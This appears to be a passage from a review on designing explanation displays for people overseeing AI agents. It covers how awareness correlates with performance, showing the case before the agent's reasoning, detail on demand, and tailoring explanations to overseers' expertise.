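If the correlation between awareness and performance is 0.26, then in a random pair of people, the one with the higher awareness score has about a 58% chance of performing better, compared with 50% if awareness and performance were unrelated. At the ends of the range of correlations, the chance is about 45% and 70%. An awareness score is therefore a weak predictor of how well one person will perform.

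These correlations also don't show how performance would change if a new display improved everyone's awareness. It could improve a lot if people were making mistakes because they lacked a particular fact, or not at all if they already had the facts they needed. Bakdash and colleagues warn that efforts to improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

Most of the transparency experiments can't show whether an explanation prevents errors by improving awareness. Only one of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed measured awareness, and Paleja and colleagues measured awareness and building time in separate experiments. A designer who wants to answer this question should measure awareness and errors in the same people.

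### Order, detail on demand and expertise

The results suggest showing the case before the system's reasoning. For a proposed merge, the engineer would first see the two customer records, with a warning about anything unusual, and then the agent's recommendation and reasons. This order gives the engineer a chance to notice a problem before the explanation takes up their attention. The apartment experiments directly support including the warning, but a warning only works for oddities the software can recognise.

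Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's. This takes time, so it is impractical for thousands of merges. An organisation could reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse, or for a random sample.

A third suggestion is to hide the model's internal workings until the user asks for them. This would reduce clutter, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not tested it. People who don't suspect a problem have no reason to ask, so facts that could change a decision should stay visible, including a short statement of the agent's uncertainties. The full matching rule can be one click away, and the software could open it automatically when a case looks unusual.

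When time is very short, the display should probably show the agent's action and its likely result first, as Chen and colleagues propose. The ship navigators needed longer to understand the system's decisions when they also saw its reasoning, which supports leaving the reasons until later. But this finding doesn't show that people make good decisions without the reasons, so an organisation should test whether they do before relying on such a display.

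Expertise matters too, but designers need to distinguish skill at the task from familiarity with the agent. The Minecraft experts were good at the game, and their robot's behaviour was fairly easy to anticipate. An engineer with ten years of database experience may know nothing about a new agent and need its explanations as much as a beginner does. Someone who has supervised that agent for months might do better with fewer explanations.

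New overseers could start with a short status message and turn on more detail as they learn, while experienced ones could turn off routine explanations. Neither group should be able to turn off warnings about unusual cases, since the agent's behaviour in those cases may be new even to an expert. After an agent update, fuller explanations should come back on for everyone, because what experienced overseers learned about the old version may no longer be true.
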